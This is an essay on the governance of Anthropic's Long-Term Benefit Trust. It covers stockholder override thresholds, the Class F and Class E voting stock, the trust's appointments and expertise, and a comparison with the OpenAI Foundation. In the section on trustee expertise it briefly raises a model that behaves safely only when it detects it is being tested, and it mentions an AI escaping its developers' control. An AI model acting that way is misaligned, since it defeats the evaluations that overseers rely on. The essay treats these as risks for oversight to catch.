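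Paying Class T directors in stock would fit poorly with Anthropic's own reasoning. In 2023, the company listed three pressures on directors to favor stockholders: stockholders elect them, stockholders can sue them, and they are paid in stock. The trust changes who elects most of the directors, but stockholders keep the right to sue. If Class T directors also receive stock, Anthropic has removed only the first pressure, and only for four seats.

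The size of the stake also matters. If holding back a model cut Anthropic's value by 1%, a Class T director with $1 million of stock would lose $10,000. Weinberg and Pau report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns roughly 2% of the company, so he would lose about $300 million. In dollars, the director is far closer to the trustees, who would lose nothing, than to Amodei. The loss would matter even less to a director like Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, whom KSL describes as a billionaire.

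The trustees' lack of a financial stake could help only when they choose or replace directors. They can ask candidates what they own and refuse to elect anyone whose stake is too large. It would be simpler for Anthropic to pay Class T directors a fixed cash fee. People disagree about how much a modest amount of stock affects a director's judgment, and some investors would object to a board majority with nothing invested in the company. But Anthropic has already accepted trustees with no financial stake, and the directors are the ones who vote on the company's decisions.

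## Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers over the trustees' objections. It did not say how large the supermajority had to be, and it kept the trust agreement private for another three years. Since the company's listing in November 2026, the founders and employees have been better placed than outside investors to overrule the trustees.

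### The 2023 failsafe

According to Morley and colleagues, the original design allowed major changes to the trust in three ways. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could make a change alone, which was the only way to overrule the trustees because the other two required their consent.

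The same amendment procedures covered the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company. This should have stopped anyone from getting around the rules in one document by amending another that was easier to change, though the charter turned out to have an extra requirement for amendments.

The supermajority required for an override grew over time. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic expected to learn from experience, and that commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful. Making an override harder over time lets a company fix a bad design early without leaving the trust easy to overrule permanently.

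Zach Stein-Perlman found the voting thresholds in the charter and quoted the clause in full in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could overrule the trust by passing either of two tests. The first counted all general votes together, excluding Class T. The second required three groups of stockholders, counted separately, to all agree. Both tests changed a year after the Final Phase-In Date. Stein-Perlman put that date in November 2024, when the trust was due to gain the right to elect three of the then five directors.

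| Test | Stock counted | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single count | All stock with a general vote | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| Separate groups | Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Separate groups | Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Separate groups | Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |

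The reported thresholds of 75% and 85% are correct, but they describe only the single count. The group test could be much easier to pass. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the founders had 40 votes out of 100, the Series A investors 15, later investors with voting preferred stock 35, and employees and others 10. Before November 2025, the single count would have required 75 votes. The group test would have required 21 from the founders, 8 from the Series A investors and 18 from the later investors, for a total of 47. After November 2025, the single count would have required 85 votes and the group test 65.

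Stein-Perlman thought that if Anthropic had used "supermajorities" to mean simple majorities in three groups, the word would be odd and misleading. That criticism seems fair for the period before November 2025. The later version requires a real supermajority in two of the three groups.

The group test also gave the founders a veto. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing. If their voting stock was similarly equal under the old charter, an override needed the support of four founders before November 2025 and six afterwards, since five of seven is only 71%. Any two founders could therefore block an override after that change. Outside investors could overrule the trust without the founders only through the single count, and only if the founders together held 15% or less of all votes.

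### Why the charter was the harder document to change

Changing the trust's rights in the charter required stockholder votes and, Stein-Perlman found, the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of its own directors would have had to vote to weaken it. On a full board of seven, it would mean six directors, including at least three of the four Class T directors.

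Delaware's corporation statute also protects the trust, which owns all of Class T, by giving each class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would change its powers for the worse. Delaware courts have allowed companies to avoid this vote through a merger that replaces the stock, unless the charter forbids it. But a merger needs the board's approval too.

The charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 had no clause that let other stockholders override the trust, according to loops. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock only if both the trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, and presumed that some large majority of stockholders could use it to dissolve the trust.

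Changing the trust agreement could be as effective as changing the charter, because the agreement determines who the trustees are and how they choose their successors. If stockholders amended it to let themselves pick the trustees, the Class T share would still elect four directors, but the stockholders' chosen trustees would vote it. The charter would not need to change. It is unclear whether the 75% board requirement also protected the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues describe one harmonized set of procedures for all the documents, which suggests the same stockholder threshold but doesn't settle whether the board also had to agree.

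### Enforcement

Anthropic and its long-standing stockholders can also enforce the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman first thought this sounded like an easy way to subvert the trust. In a later comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman wrote that an independent person had said this power was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its rules. Stein-Perlman had not verified this, but it fits the law on purpose trusts, which have no beneficiaries to sue the trustees.

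But the rules include the trust's purpose, which includes profit. Another commenter asked whether trustees who must ensure that Anthropic combines its mission with "its pursuit of profit" have a duty to make sure the company is profitable. If they do, stockholders could sue trustees who kept electing directors opposed to every new model. A court would probably give the trustees a lot of room to balance the two aims, but even an unsuccessful suit would take up the time of trustees who already have other jobs.

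The minimum holding period helps protect the trustees because an investor cannot buy a large block of shares and immediately sue them. A suit by the company itself is less of a threat while the trustees and the directors they elect agree, because a board normally decides whether its company sues, and the trust elects most of the board.

### Was the trust ever powerless?

Before obtaining the charter, Stein-Perlman published "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless" on AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the safety practices of AI companies. The argument starts from Anthropic's undisputed statement that stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

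The next step in the argument was that the override might be easy to use. Nobody outside Anthropic knew the thresholds, and a few profit-motivated investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough votes to reach them. Later evidence has weakened this part of the argument the most. Lichtenberg lists both companies as holders of the nonvoting Class N stock. After studying the charter and public information about Anthropic's investors, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". The suspicion about enforcement also became much weaker.

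AI Lab Watch also argued that stockholders might never need to use their power, because the threat of it could be enough to stop the trustees from opposing them. This is true of any override to some degree, but it is less worrying if an override requires 85% of the vote than if it requires 51%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the earlier claim that an override would be easy.

In the last step, Stein-Perlman gave far too much weight to Anthropic's silence, reasoning that the company could easily have published a percentage, so the most likely explanation was that the details would look bad. Secrecy was some evidence of weak terms, but private companies often keep their contracts secret out of habit or on their lawyers' advice. Anyone could order a copy of the charter from the State of Delaware, and its terms were better than Stein-Perlman had feared.

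"Powerless" was therefore too strong, though the title included "maybe" and the post's claim was only that public information was consistent with a weak trust. One reader replied that few boards are very effective in practice and that outsiders should expect the same of this one until they see good evidence otherwise. Another reader distinguished between bodies that are ineffective by design and those that are ineffective in practice. The charter is good evidence about the trust's design, but it cannot show whether trustees would use their powers against the company's wishes.

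Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy has held up better than the suspicion about the thresholds. AI Lab Watch had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least let an auditor read it and report their impressions, and to commit to announcing any change in the trust's powers. On October 7, 2026, loops was still asking for the agreement. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed it on October 26 as Exhibit 99.1 to its registration statement, with the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2. By then the company had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and it priced its shares 23 days after the filing.

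Being listed should make future changes easier to spot. US securities rules generally require a public company to report a charter amendment within four business days, unless it has already described the amendment in materials for a stockholder vote. The same rule may not cover amendments to the trust agreement, so a promise to publish them promptly would still be useful.

### The founders' company

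The old group test could not stay the same after the listing because two of its three groups consisted of holders of preferred stock, which companies normally convert into common stock when they go public. Anthropic replaced the balance between founders and investors with one among the trust, the founders and the employees.

The founders act through the Founder LLC, a limited liability company that holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. Its first members are the Amodei siblings and Anthropic's five other co-founders: Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. A majority of the seven decides how to vote the share, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post on a draft of the prospectus. Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of at least three of the others to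 use it.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the ordinary stockholders decide the outcome. Suppose one founder has left, the remaining six split 3–3 on a proposal, and 60% of Class A votes favor it. The Class F votes then also divide 60–40, and the proposal gets 60% overall.

Issuing more stock does not dilute the Class F share, and the founders can keep it while giving away nearly all their wealth. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. The founders would then have many votes and a small stake, a little like the trustees, who own no shares. But 2% of 240 million shares is 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offering price.

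The share lapses once fewer than three founders have been left at the company for 90 days. Until then, each departure leaves fewer people in control of it. According to Popular AI, a majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the share, so if only three were left, two people could cast just over half of Anthropic's general vote.

Class F stock alone does not let the founders overrule the trust, because it carries no vote on the Class T seats. But it gives them 50.1% of the general vote, so no override that depends on that vote can pass without them. Under the old 85% test, for example, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A vote. Some of those votes would be their own, because they also hold Class A stock, and Dario Amodei votes the two charities' shares as well.

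### The employees' vote

Anthropic gave its employees a separate role through Class E stock. This class excludes the co-founders and carries votes only on certain matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". Employees lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor, according to Rijo. This precaution is sensible because a rival could otherwise gradually hire people who still had a vote on Anthropic's governance.

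A month before the public filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues. One such issue is the trust's choice of directors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), summarizing a TechCrunch report, explains that one of the four Class T directors is "designated". If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and put the decision to an employee vote.

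The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, and the trust can fill another three without the committee's approval. The designated director holds the seventh. The trust needs that seat for its majority, and it is the only one of the four Class T seats for which employees can reject the trust's choice.

Suppose the designated director votes with the three directors elected by the general vote to release a model before safety tests are complete, and the release passes 4–3. The trustees decide to replace that director. They could replace any other Class T director by voting their single share, but for this one, the nominating committee refuses and the employees vote. Assume each employee has one vote and a simple majority decides. If 2,600 side with the committee and 2,400 with the trust, the director stays and the board keeps its majority for releasing the model. If 101 of the 2,600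 had switched sides, the trustees would have won.

The real rules for counting votes may differ, and employees with more Class E stock might have more votes. The example still shows how overriding one appointment could determine what the whole board does.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and the procedure for the designated director fits that reading. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, so a founder can help start the process, and the employees finish it. But a board normally decides who sits on its committees. Unless the charter or another agreement prevents it, Class T directors who voted together could try to fill this one with people unlikely to refuse the trust's choice. If they succeeded, the founders could not send the dispute to the employees.

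A power to amend the trust agreement would go further than this. If the trust lost the dispute over the designated director, it would lose its majority but keep three directors, whereas it could lose all four if a vote changed who the trustees were. People who say that founders and employees can overrule the trust may mean either outcome.

Employees have some advantages as judges of such a dispute. They know the company much better than outside investors do, and some work on the safety tests in question. Many joined because of Anthropic's mission. But many also own ordinary stock. An employee with $5 million of it would lose $50,000 if a delayed release cut the share price by 1%. Employees also work for the executives they might have to vote against, so it would matter a great deal whether the ballot was secret.

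OpenAI's employees had no such formal role in November 2023, when its board fired chief executive Sam Altman, but they helped reverse the decision. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that Altman returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. A ballot on one director is a more orderly way for employees to disagree with an overseer, though it would not stop them from threatening to quit over something else.

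### What happens when the special shares go

Class F will eventually lapse, because people retire and die. Class T has no expiry date, but KSL reports that Anthropic has also planned for its disappearance, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Which class disappears first makes a big difference. The table assumes that if Class T disappeared, its four seats would become ordinary seats filled by the general vote.

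| Special shares in force | Who elects the four Class T seats | Who elects the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Class T and Class F | The trust | The founders, if most of them agree |
| Class T only | The trust | Class A stockholders |
| Class F only | The founders, if most of them agree | The founders, if most of them agree |
| Neither | Class A stockholders | Class A stockholders |

If the founders leave first, the trust becomes the strongest group in the company. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic then, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If Class T disappeared first, the founders could choose the whole board, so they have the most to gain from ending the trust while Class F lasts. Any override that counts general votes would need their support.

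The Class T share could also pass to someone else. Because the share carries no economic rights, a new holder could gain the right to elect most of the board without buying any of the company. The charter's public benefit provisions would only loosely restrain the directors that holder elected.

When Class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once favored this arrangement as a defense against hostile takeovers, and that most large US companies have since moved to electing every director each year. On a board of seven, the groups would probably have two, two and three members. If Class T no longer existed either, someone who bought most of the Class A stock would have to win two annual elections to get a majority. As long as the trust still elects four directors, such a buyer could win at most three seats, so the staggered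 terms add much less protection.

Staggered board terms could weaken the trust. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors who serve staggered terms only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the Class T directors serve staggered terms, the trustees will need the charter to preserve their power to replace a director simply because they have lost confidence in that person.

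### Protection from the trustees, or from their disagreement

An override is easy to defend if something has gone wrong with the trustees. They choose their own successors and have no beneficiaries, and the public cannot vote them out. If a foreign government or a rival company gained influence over three of the five, those three could refuse to renew the others' one-year terms and replace them with allies, assuming the trustees decide by simple majority. The outsider would then have enormous influence over a company worth $1.5 trillion without having bought any shares. During the weeks in 2026 when the trust had only three members, an outsider would have needed influence over only two of them.

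Lawsuits might not be enough, because trustees can make bad choices without breaking any rule, for example by electing well-meaning directors who don't understand the technology. AI Lab Watch accepted that other groups should perhaps have some power over the trust, in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate. Investors would also have been reluctant to put billions of dollars into a company whose overseers nobody could replace.

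But stockholders can reach a vote threshold without having a good reason to object to the trustees. Suppose the trust's directors correctly decide to hold back a dangerous model, and Anthropic's value falls by 10%. Stockholders lose about $150 billion at the offering price, and nobody can point to the disaster that the directors prevented. To many stockholders, the decision will look the same as a mistake. Safety decisions that cost more money will therefore lead to more votes for overruling the people behind them.

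Anthropic could design an override that better distinguishes the two situations. Requiring two votes six months apart would give the trustees time to explain a decision that was unpopular at first. That process would be too slow if hostile trustees were about to hand over control of the company, so a court could have the power to suspend them in the meantime. Limiting the employees' vote to one seat is also a reasonable compromise in principle, but choosing the seat that decides the majority makes it a much larger concession than it appears.

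The distribution of votes has also changed since Anthropic designed the failsafe. In 2023 Anthropic was worried about a board that answered only to investors, and the override reassured those investors that they would still have some power. By the end of 2026 outside investors had few ways to resist the founders, let alone the trust. The trustees' most likely opponents are now the founders, who run the company, own billions of dollars of its stock and control most of the general vote. Their influence over an override usefully protects against bad trustees if they remain as committed to safety as they say they are, but it also lets them weaken the trust's check on them if their own judgment is the problem.

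## What the trust has done with its powers

There is no public sign that anyone has overruled the trust since 2023, or that the trustees have given stockholders a reason to do so. Outsiders can judge the trust mostly by its appointments. By late October 2026 the trustees had chosen four new trustees and probably four directors, but had left seats on both the trust and the board empty for long periods.

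### Nine trustees in three years

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, whom the company introduced in September 2023.

| Trustee | Field | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | National security and technology policy | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management | 2023 | January 2026 |
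| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics | October 2026 | |

Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, a research organization that works on AI policy, left the trust to avoid conflicts of interest. Christiano left to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trustees then took 14 months to elect a new member. During that time the only members were Shah, Bahl and Robinson, who all ran charities.

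The trust has had three or four members ever since. It had only three for about 22 of the 37 months between September 2023 and October 2026. Kingston, a business ethics professor, noticed the small number after Cuéllar left for a job at Anthropic, and wondered whether investors had used a supermajority vote to shrink the trust. Apparently they had not, because Kahn reports that Stubbs took one of two open seats.

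Some turnover is inevitable when a body recruits people who already have important jobs. The delays in replacing trustees are harder to excuse, since the remaining trustees can elect new ones without anyone's permission. If they decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen a director of Anthropic for most of the trust's existence.

### The directors it elected

The trust has certainly elected three directors. Kingston points out that Anthropic credited the trust when it announced Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings of Netflix. In April 2026 Anthropic also credited the trust with appointing Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, and said that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. The board then had seven members, so the trust must have appointed a fourth.

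Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced in February 2026 that Chris Liddell was joining its board. loops counts Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi as already filling the three seats that stockholders elect, and infers that the trust elected Liddell. Kingston first reached the same conclusion but, after a suggestion from Stein-Perlman, thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as the fourth.

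Liddell is the better guess. If Amodei had already held one of the trust's seats when Hastings joined in May 2025, the trust would already have appointed three of the five directors, and Anthropic would have had little reason to present a majority as news 11 months later. If Kingston's later view is right, the trust used one of its four seats for Amodei, the company's own president.

The table compares the seats the trust could fill with those it has filled. It counts Liddell as the trust's choice and dates the right to a third seat to November 2024, following Stein-Perlman.

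| Starting | What changed | Seats the trust could fill | Directors it had in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Anthropic creates Class T stock | 1 | 0 |
| May 2024 | Kreps joins | At least 1 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The trust's right grows to three seats | 3 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 3 | 2 |
| February 2026 | The right grows to four seats, and Liddell joins | 4 | 3 |
| April 14, 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 | 4 |
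| May 22, 2026 | Kreps leaves | 4 | 3 |

From November 2024 to early October 2026, the trust had all its directors in place for only 38 days. Anthropic kept its promise to give the trust the right to elect a majority of directors, but Kingston answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust actually elects a majority.

The trustees may not be to blame for the whole delay. On a board of five, three Class T seats left only two for everyone else, but the Amodeis and Razavi held three seats between them. To give its third seat to an outsider, the trust would have had to displace one of them or wait for the board to grow. The board grew, and the trust probably filled two more seats within about two months of gaining the right to fill four. The shortage of seats doesn't explain why the trust had no director in its first year, or why it had one instead of two between November 2024 and May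 2025.

The vacancy after Kreps is also hard to explain. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest, which can arise suddenly, so the trustees may have had no candidate ready. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and because directors can be personally liable for errors in a registration statement, some candidates may have preferred to wait until after the listing. Still, the seat had been empty for four and a half months when loops wrote on October 7. During that time the trust's directors had no majority, and the chief executive could break a tie against them.

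Anthropic's website lists no new trustee or director between the public filing on October 26 and November 10, when its *Announcements* page recorded the start of presentations to investors. Kreps's seat and the fifth place on the trust were therefore probably still open when Anthropic began selling its shares to the public.

### Advice and consultation

Bilanz describes the trust's influence on Anthropic as enormous, but the best evidence for this is the trust's power to choose directors. Public examples of the trustees changing a particular decision are hard to find.

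Anthropic gave the trust a formal role in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and what protections they need. The first version, published in September 2023, required the board to consult the trust before approving changes to the policy. The October 2024 version added a step for individual models. If the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided that a model was safe to release under its existing protections, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust before releasing it.

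These rules let trustees object while it could still make a difference. They did not require anyone to act on an objection, and even the board's role in a release is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that the company defer to the board on such questions.

There is little public evidence of direct contact between the trustees and the board's safety and risk committee. They probably do talk, since the trust appears to have elected both of the committee's members. Regular meetings between them would be useful, because the committee should see warnings about a model long before they reach the full board.

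The trustees also address the public directly, in a two-page commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). It follows 12 pages in which the company assesses its own progress. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress "on faith". Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

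An annual commentary is a good idea because it lets the trustees criticize the company without creating a crisis. If they had to call a press conference to express any doubt, they would probably do so only over something disastrous. But Anthropic publishes the commentary and its president introduces it, so it is a weaker sign of independence than a report the trustees issued themselves. The commentary would be far more useful if the trustees named a decision they disagreed with, or set a target that readers could check the following year, than if they offered general praise or concern.

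### Are they the right experts?

Anthropic listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise in 2023 and again in its October 2026 filing. But the trust has had no career AI safety researcher among its members since Christiano left in April 2024.

Stein-Perlman raised this problem in a comment that Kingston quotes, calling it "maybe quite concerning" if the trust's two AI safety experts had left without similar replacements while the trust put people from other fields on the board. The trustees' later choices fit that description, since the directors they elected came from software, entertainment, finance and government, and medicine. Kreps joined the board in May 2024 as Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was leaving it. Christiano, the trust's best-known safety expert, now helps oversee one of Anthropic's main rivals. He joined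 the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, and Stokel-Walker reports that he also observes meetings of OpenAI's commercial board without a vote.

Anthropic has given specific reasons for its recent choices:

- **Narasimhan.** He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Shah, who chairs the trust, said it appoints directors who will balance the company's commitments to stockholders and the public, and praised Narasimhan's record of handling new science responsibly.
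- **Bernanke.** He led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and crises. Daniela Amodei said in July that he would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. The same announcement by Anthropic explains that trustees should bring expertise from a wide range of areas.
- **Stubbs.** He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. According to Kahn, Amodei praised him for following evidence against the prevailing view in his field, and Shah cited his experience of running large scientific projects.

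These are good reasons. A drug company cannot sell a medicine until it has shown regulators that it is safe and works, and its chief executive has to cancel products after spending large sums on them. Few AI researchers have done that. Bernanke knows how a failure at one institution can spread to others, and how hard it is to get people to prepare for a crisis that has not happened. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called him a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question.

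He also seems to take extreme risks from AI seriously. Kingston notes that he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. His endorsement suggests that trustees from outside the field can care about more than ordinary corporate governance.

However, trustees can care about a risk without being able to judge it. Suppose management tells them that a new model behaved safely in 98% of its tests. A good generalist would ask about the other 2%. A safety researcher would also ask whether the model could tell it was being tested, since a model that behaves well only when it detects a test might get the same score. Trustees who don't know to ask this could misjudge the model's safety even if they are independent and diligent.

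The Public Benefit Report defines success for Anthropic by five goals, which it calls pillars. One is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and no current trustee has worked mainly on those. Bernanke's experience fits the goal of prosperity, Fontaine's fits democracy and global stability, and Shah's fits sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Cuéllar was a good match for the fifth goal, making AI safety a universal practice backed by law, but he has left the trust.

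Stubbs comes closest, as a scientist who uses AI tools every day and has written about how to reproduce research done with them. He also advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI until October 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that as an adviser he helped secure the faculty's access to leading models, including Claude. That gave him useful experience of what a customer wants from AI, which is quite different from studying how an AI system might escape its developers' control. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, so it would be sensible for him to stay out of any choice there between Claude and its competitors.

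The strongest defense of the trust's choices is that Anthropic already employs many safety researchers, and several of its founders are researchers, so outsiders who know how large institutions fail may add more than another safety expert would. The trustees can also ask the company for resources, which could pay for independent technical advice. Safety experts are also hard to recruit, because many of them work for a rival, the government or an organization that Anthropic might fund.

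But employees report to the managers the trust is meant to check, and trustees have to suspect a problem before they hire someone to investigate. Mowshowitz is right to see the trust as mainly a governance body, and a majority of safety researchers would be a mistake, because they would probably know less about running a company and might all share the same assumptions. One or two would be enough to ask the technical questions, and the trust had a seat open for one the whole time it was choosing generalists.

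### What silence can show

No dispute between the trust and Anthropic has become public. This could be because the trustees agree with management, change its decisions in private, or do very little, and an outsider would have difficulty telling which.

A year without a public clash does little to distinguish these three explanations. As a rough calculation, suppose someone starts by thinking they are equally likely. They estimate the chance of such a year at 95% if the trustees agree with management, 90% if they influence it quietly and 99% if they are inactive. After a year without a clash, the probabilities should be about 33%, 32% and 35%, barely changed from one third each.

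Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as describing a core business plan to "close the loop", meaning that AI would increasingly build better AI. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. The trust was created for decisions like these. The trustees might have supported the plan, persuaded the company to add precautions, or never discussed it in detail.

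Each explanation is plausible. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, so broad agreement would not be surprising. Trustees may also have influence in private, because they attend board meetings and an executive who expects them to object may change a proposal before they do. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is a gamble on their character. People of good character might well prefer to settle a disagreement quietly.

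The empty seats are some evidence that the trustees are inactive, because outsiders can observe appointments better than the rest of the trustees' work. Continuing the example, suppose inactive trustees are twice as likely as active ones to leave a board seat empty for more than four months. The probability of inactivity would then rise from 35% to about 52%. But the twofold difference is a guess, and careful trustees might also take a long time to find the right person.

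Better evidence would have to come from the trust or the company. Speaking about OpenAI, the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it doesn't have to publish much. The trustees could publish how often they met, which policy changes Anthropic consulted them about and why a seat had stayed empty, without revealing trade secrets. They could also describe a disagreement about a model a year after its release, when the details would matter less to competitors.

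## Equity-funded foundations compared with the trust

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of Anthropic's main rivals, also has an overseer with a public mission. The OpenAI Foundation, now the richest charity in the United States, chooses the directors of OpenAI's business, much as Anthropic's trustees choose most of Anthropic's. But the foundation also owns a large part of the business, so a safety decision that made OpenAI less valuable would make the foundation poorer. Anthropic's trust would not lose money if Anthropic's value fell.

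### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and controls

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation then held a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

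OpenAI's foundation had about $14 million in cash at the start of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By the end of that year it had $140.2 billion of stock and rights to another $26.8 billion, more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation had.

Those rights include a warrant, a contract that lets the foundation receive more shares if the share price passes a set level. OpenAI says the price must rise more than tenfold after 15 years, which is about 16.6% a year. The further the price ends above that level, the more shares the foundation gets.

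A warrant like this gives the foundation a financial incentive to favor risk. Suppose one plan for the company is certain to multiply the share price by nine, while another has an even chance of multiplying it by 18 or making the shares worthless. The foundation's ordinary shares do equally well on average under both plans, but the warrant pays nothing under the first and has a 50% chance of paying under the second.

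The OpenAI Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time, regardless of the size of its stake. Anthropic's trustees fill only four of the seven seats on its board.

OpenAI's foundation and company have mostly had the same directors. When the restructuring closed, the foundation's board had eight members, including chief executive Sam Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says this overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who joined the foundation in September 2026, appears to be that director.

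State attorneys general have more influence over this arrangement than any public official has over the trust. OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year before it restructured. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, published her terms in an October 2025 statement. Under those terms, Kolter's committee can stop the release of a model even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. OpenAI must also notify Jennings's office before significantly changing its governance.

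On paper, the rule about safety decisions is stricter than any rule for Anthropic's directors, who must weigh stockholders' interests even when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | About $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all in OpenAI stock and rights to stock | One Class T share with no economic rights |
| Board seats it fills | All | Four of seven, one of them subject to approval |
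| Staff and budget | A growing staff; $41 million of grants in 2025 and far more in 2026 | No known staff; trustees receive fees, probably from Anthropic |
| Legal duty | Pursue a charitable mission: that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | Ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances profit, its public benefit and the people it affects |
| Who can enforce the duty | State attorneys general | Anthropic and groups of long-standing stockholders |
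| Who can overrule it | A court, if it breaks charity law | A large enough stockholder vote; for one seat, the nominating committee and employees |

No OpenAI investor has a published right to overrule the foundation, but pressure from investors and staff helped reverse Altman's firing in 2023.

### What a 10% fall would cost each overseer

OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). If the foundation still held 26% of the company, its shares were worth $325 billion. A safety delay that lowered the company's value by 10% would then cost the foundation $32.5 billion.

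The trust would lose nothing from the same percentage fall at Anthropic.

The foundation's stake has probably shrunk a little, because selling new shares to investors reduces everyone else's percentage. The table shows how much this matters, and also includes a 50% stake for reasons explained below.

| Overseer's stake | Value before the delay | Loss if the company's value falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
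| OpenAI Foundation, 26% | $325 billion | $32.5 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation, if new shares had cut its stake to 22% | $275 billion | $27.5 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation, if it had received 50% | $625 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, 0% | $0 | $0 |

These figures leave out the warrant, which would probably lose more than 10% of its value because a lower share price makes a tenfold rise less likely.

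The $32.5 billion is nearly 800 times what the foundation gave away in 2025. It is also more than the $25 billion that the foundation plans to spend on medical research and AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. A director who took that plan seriously could reasonably see the delay as costing more than the entire program.

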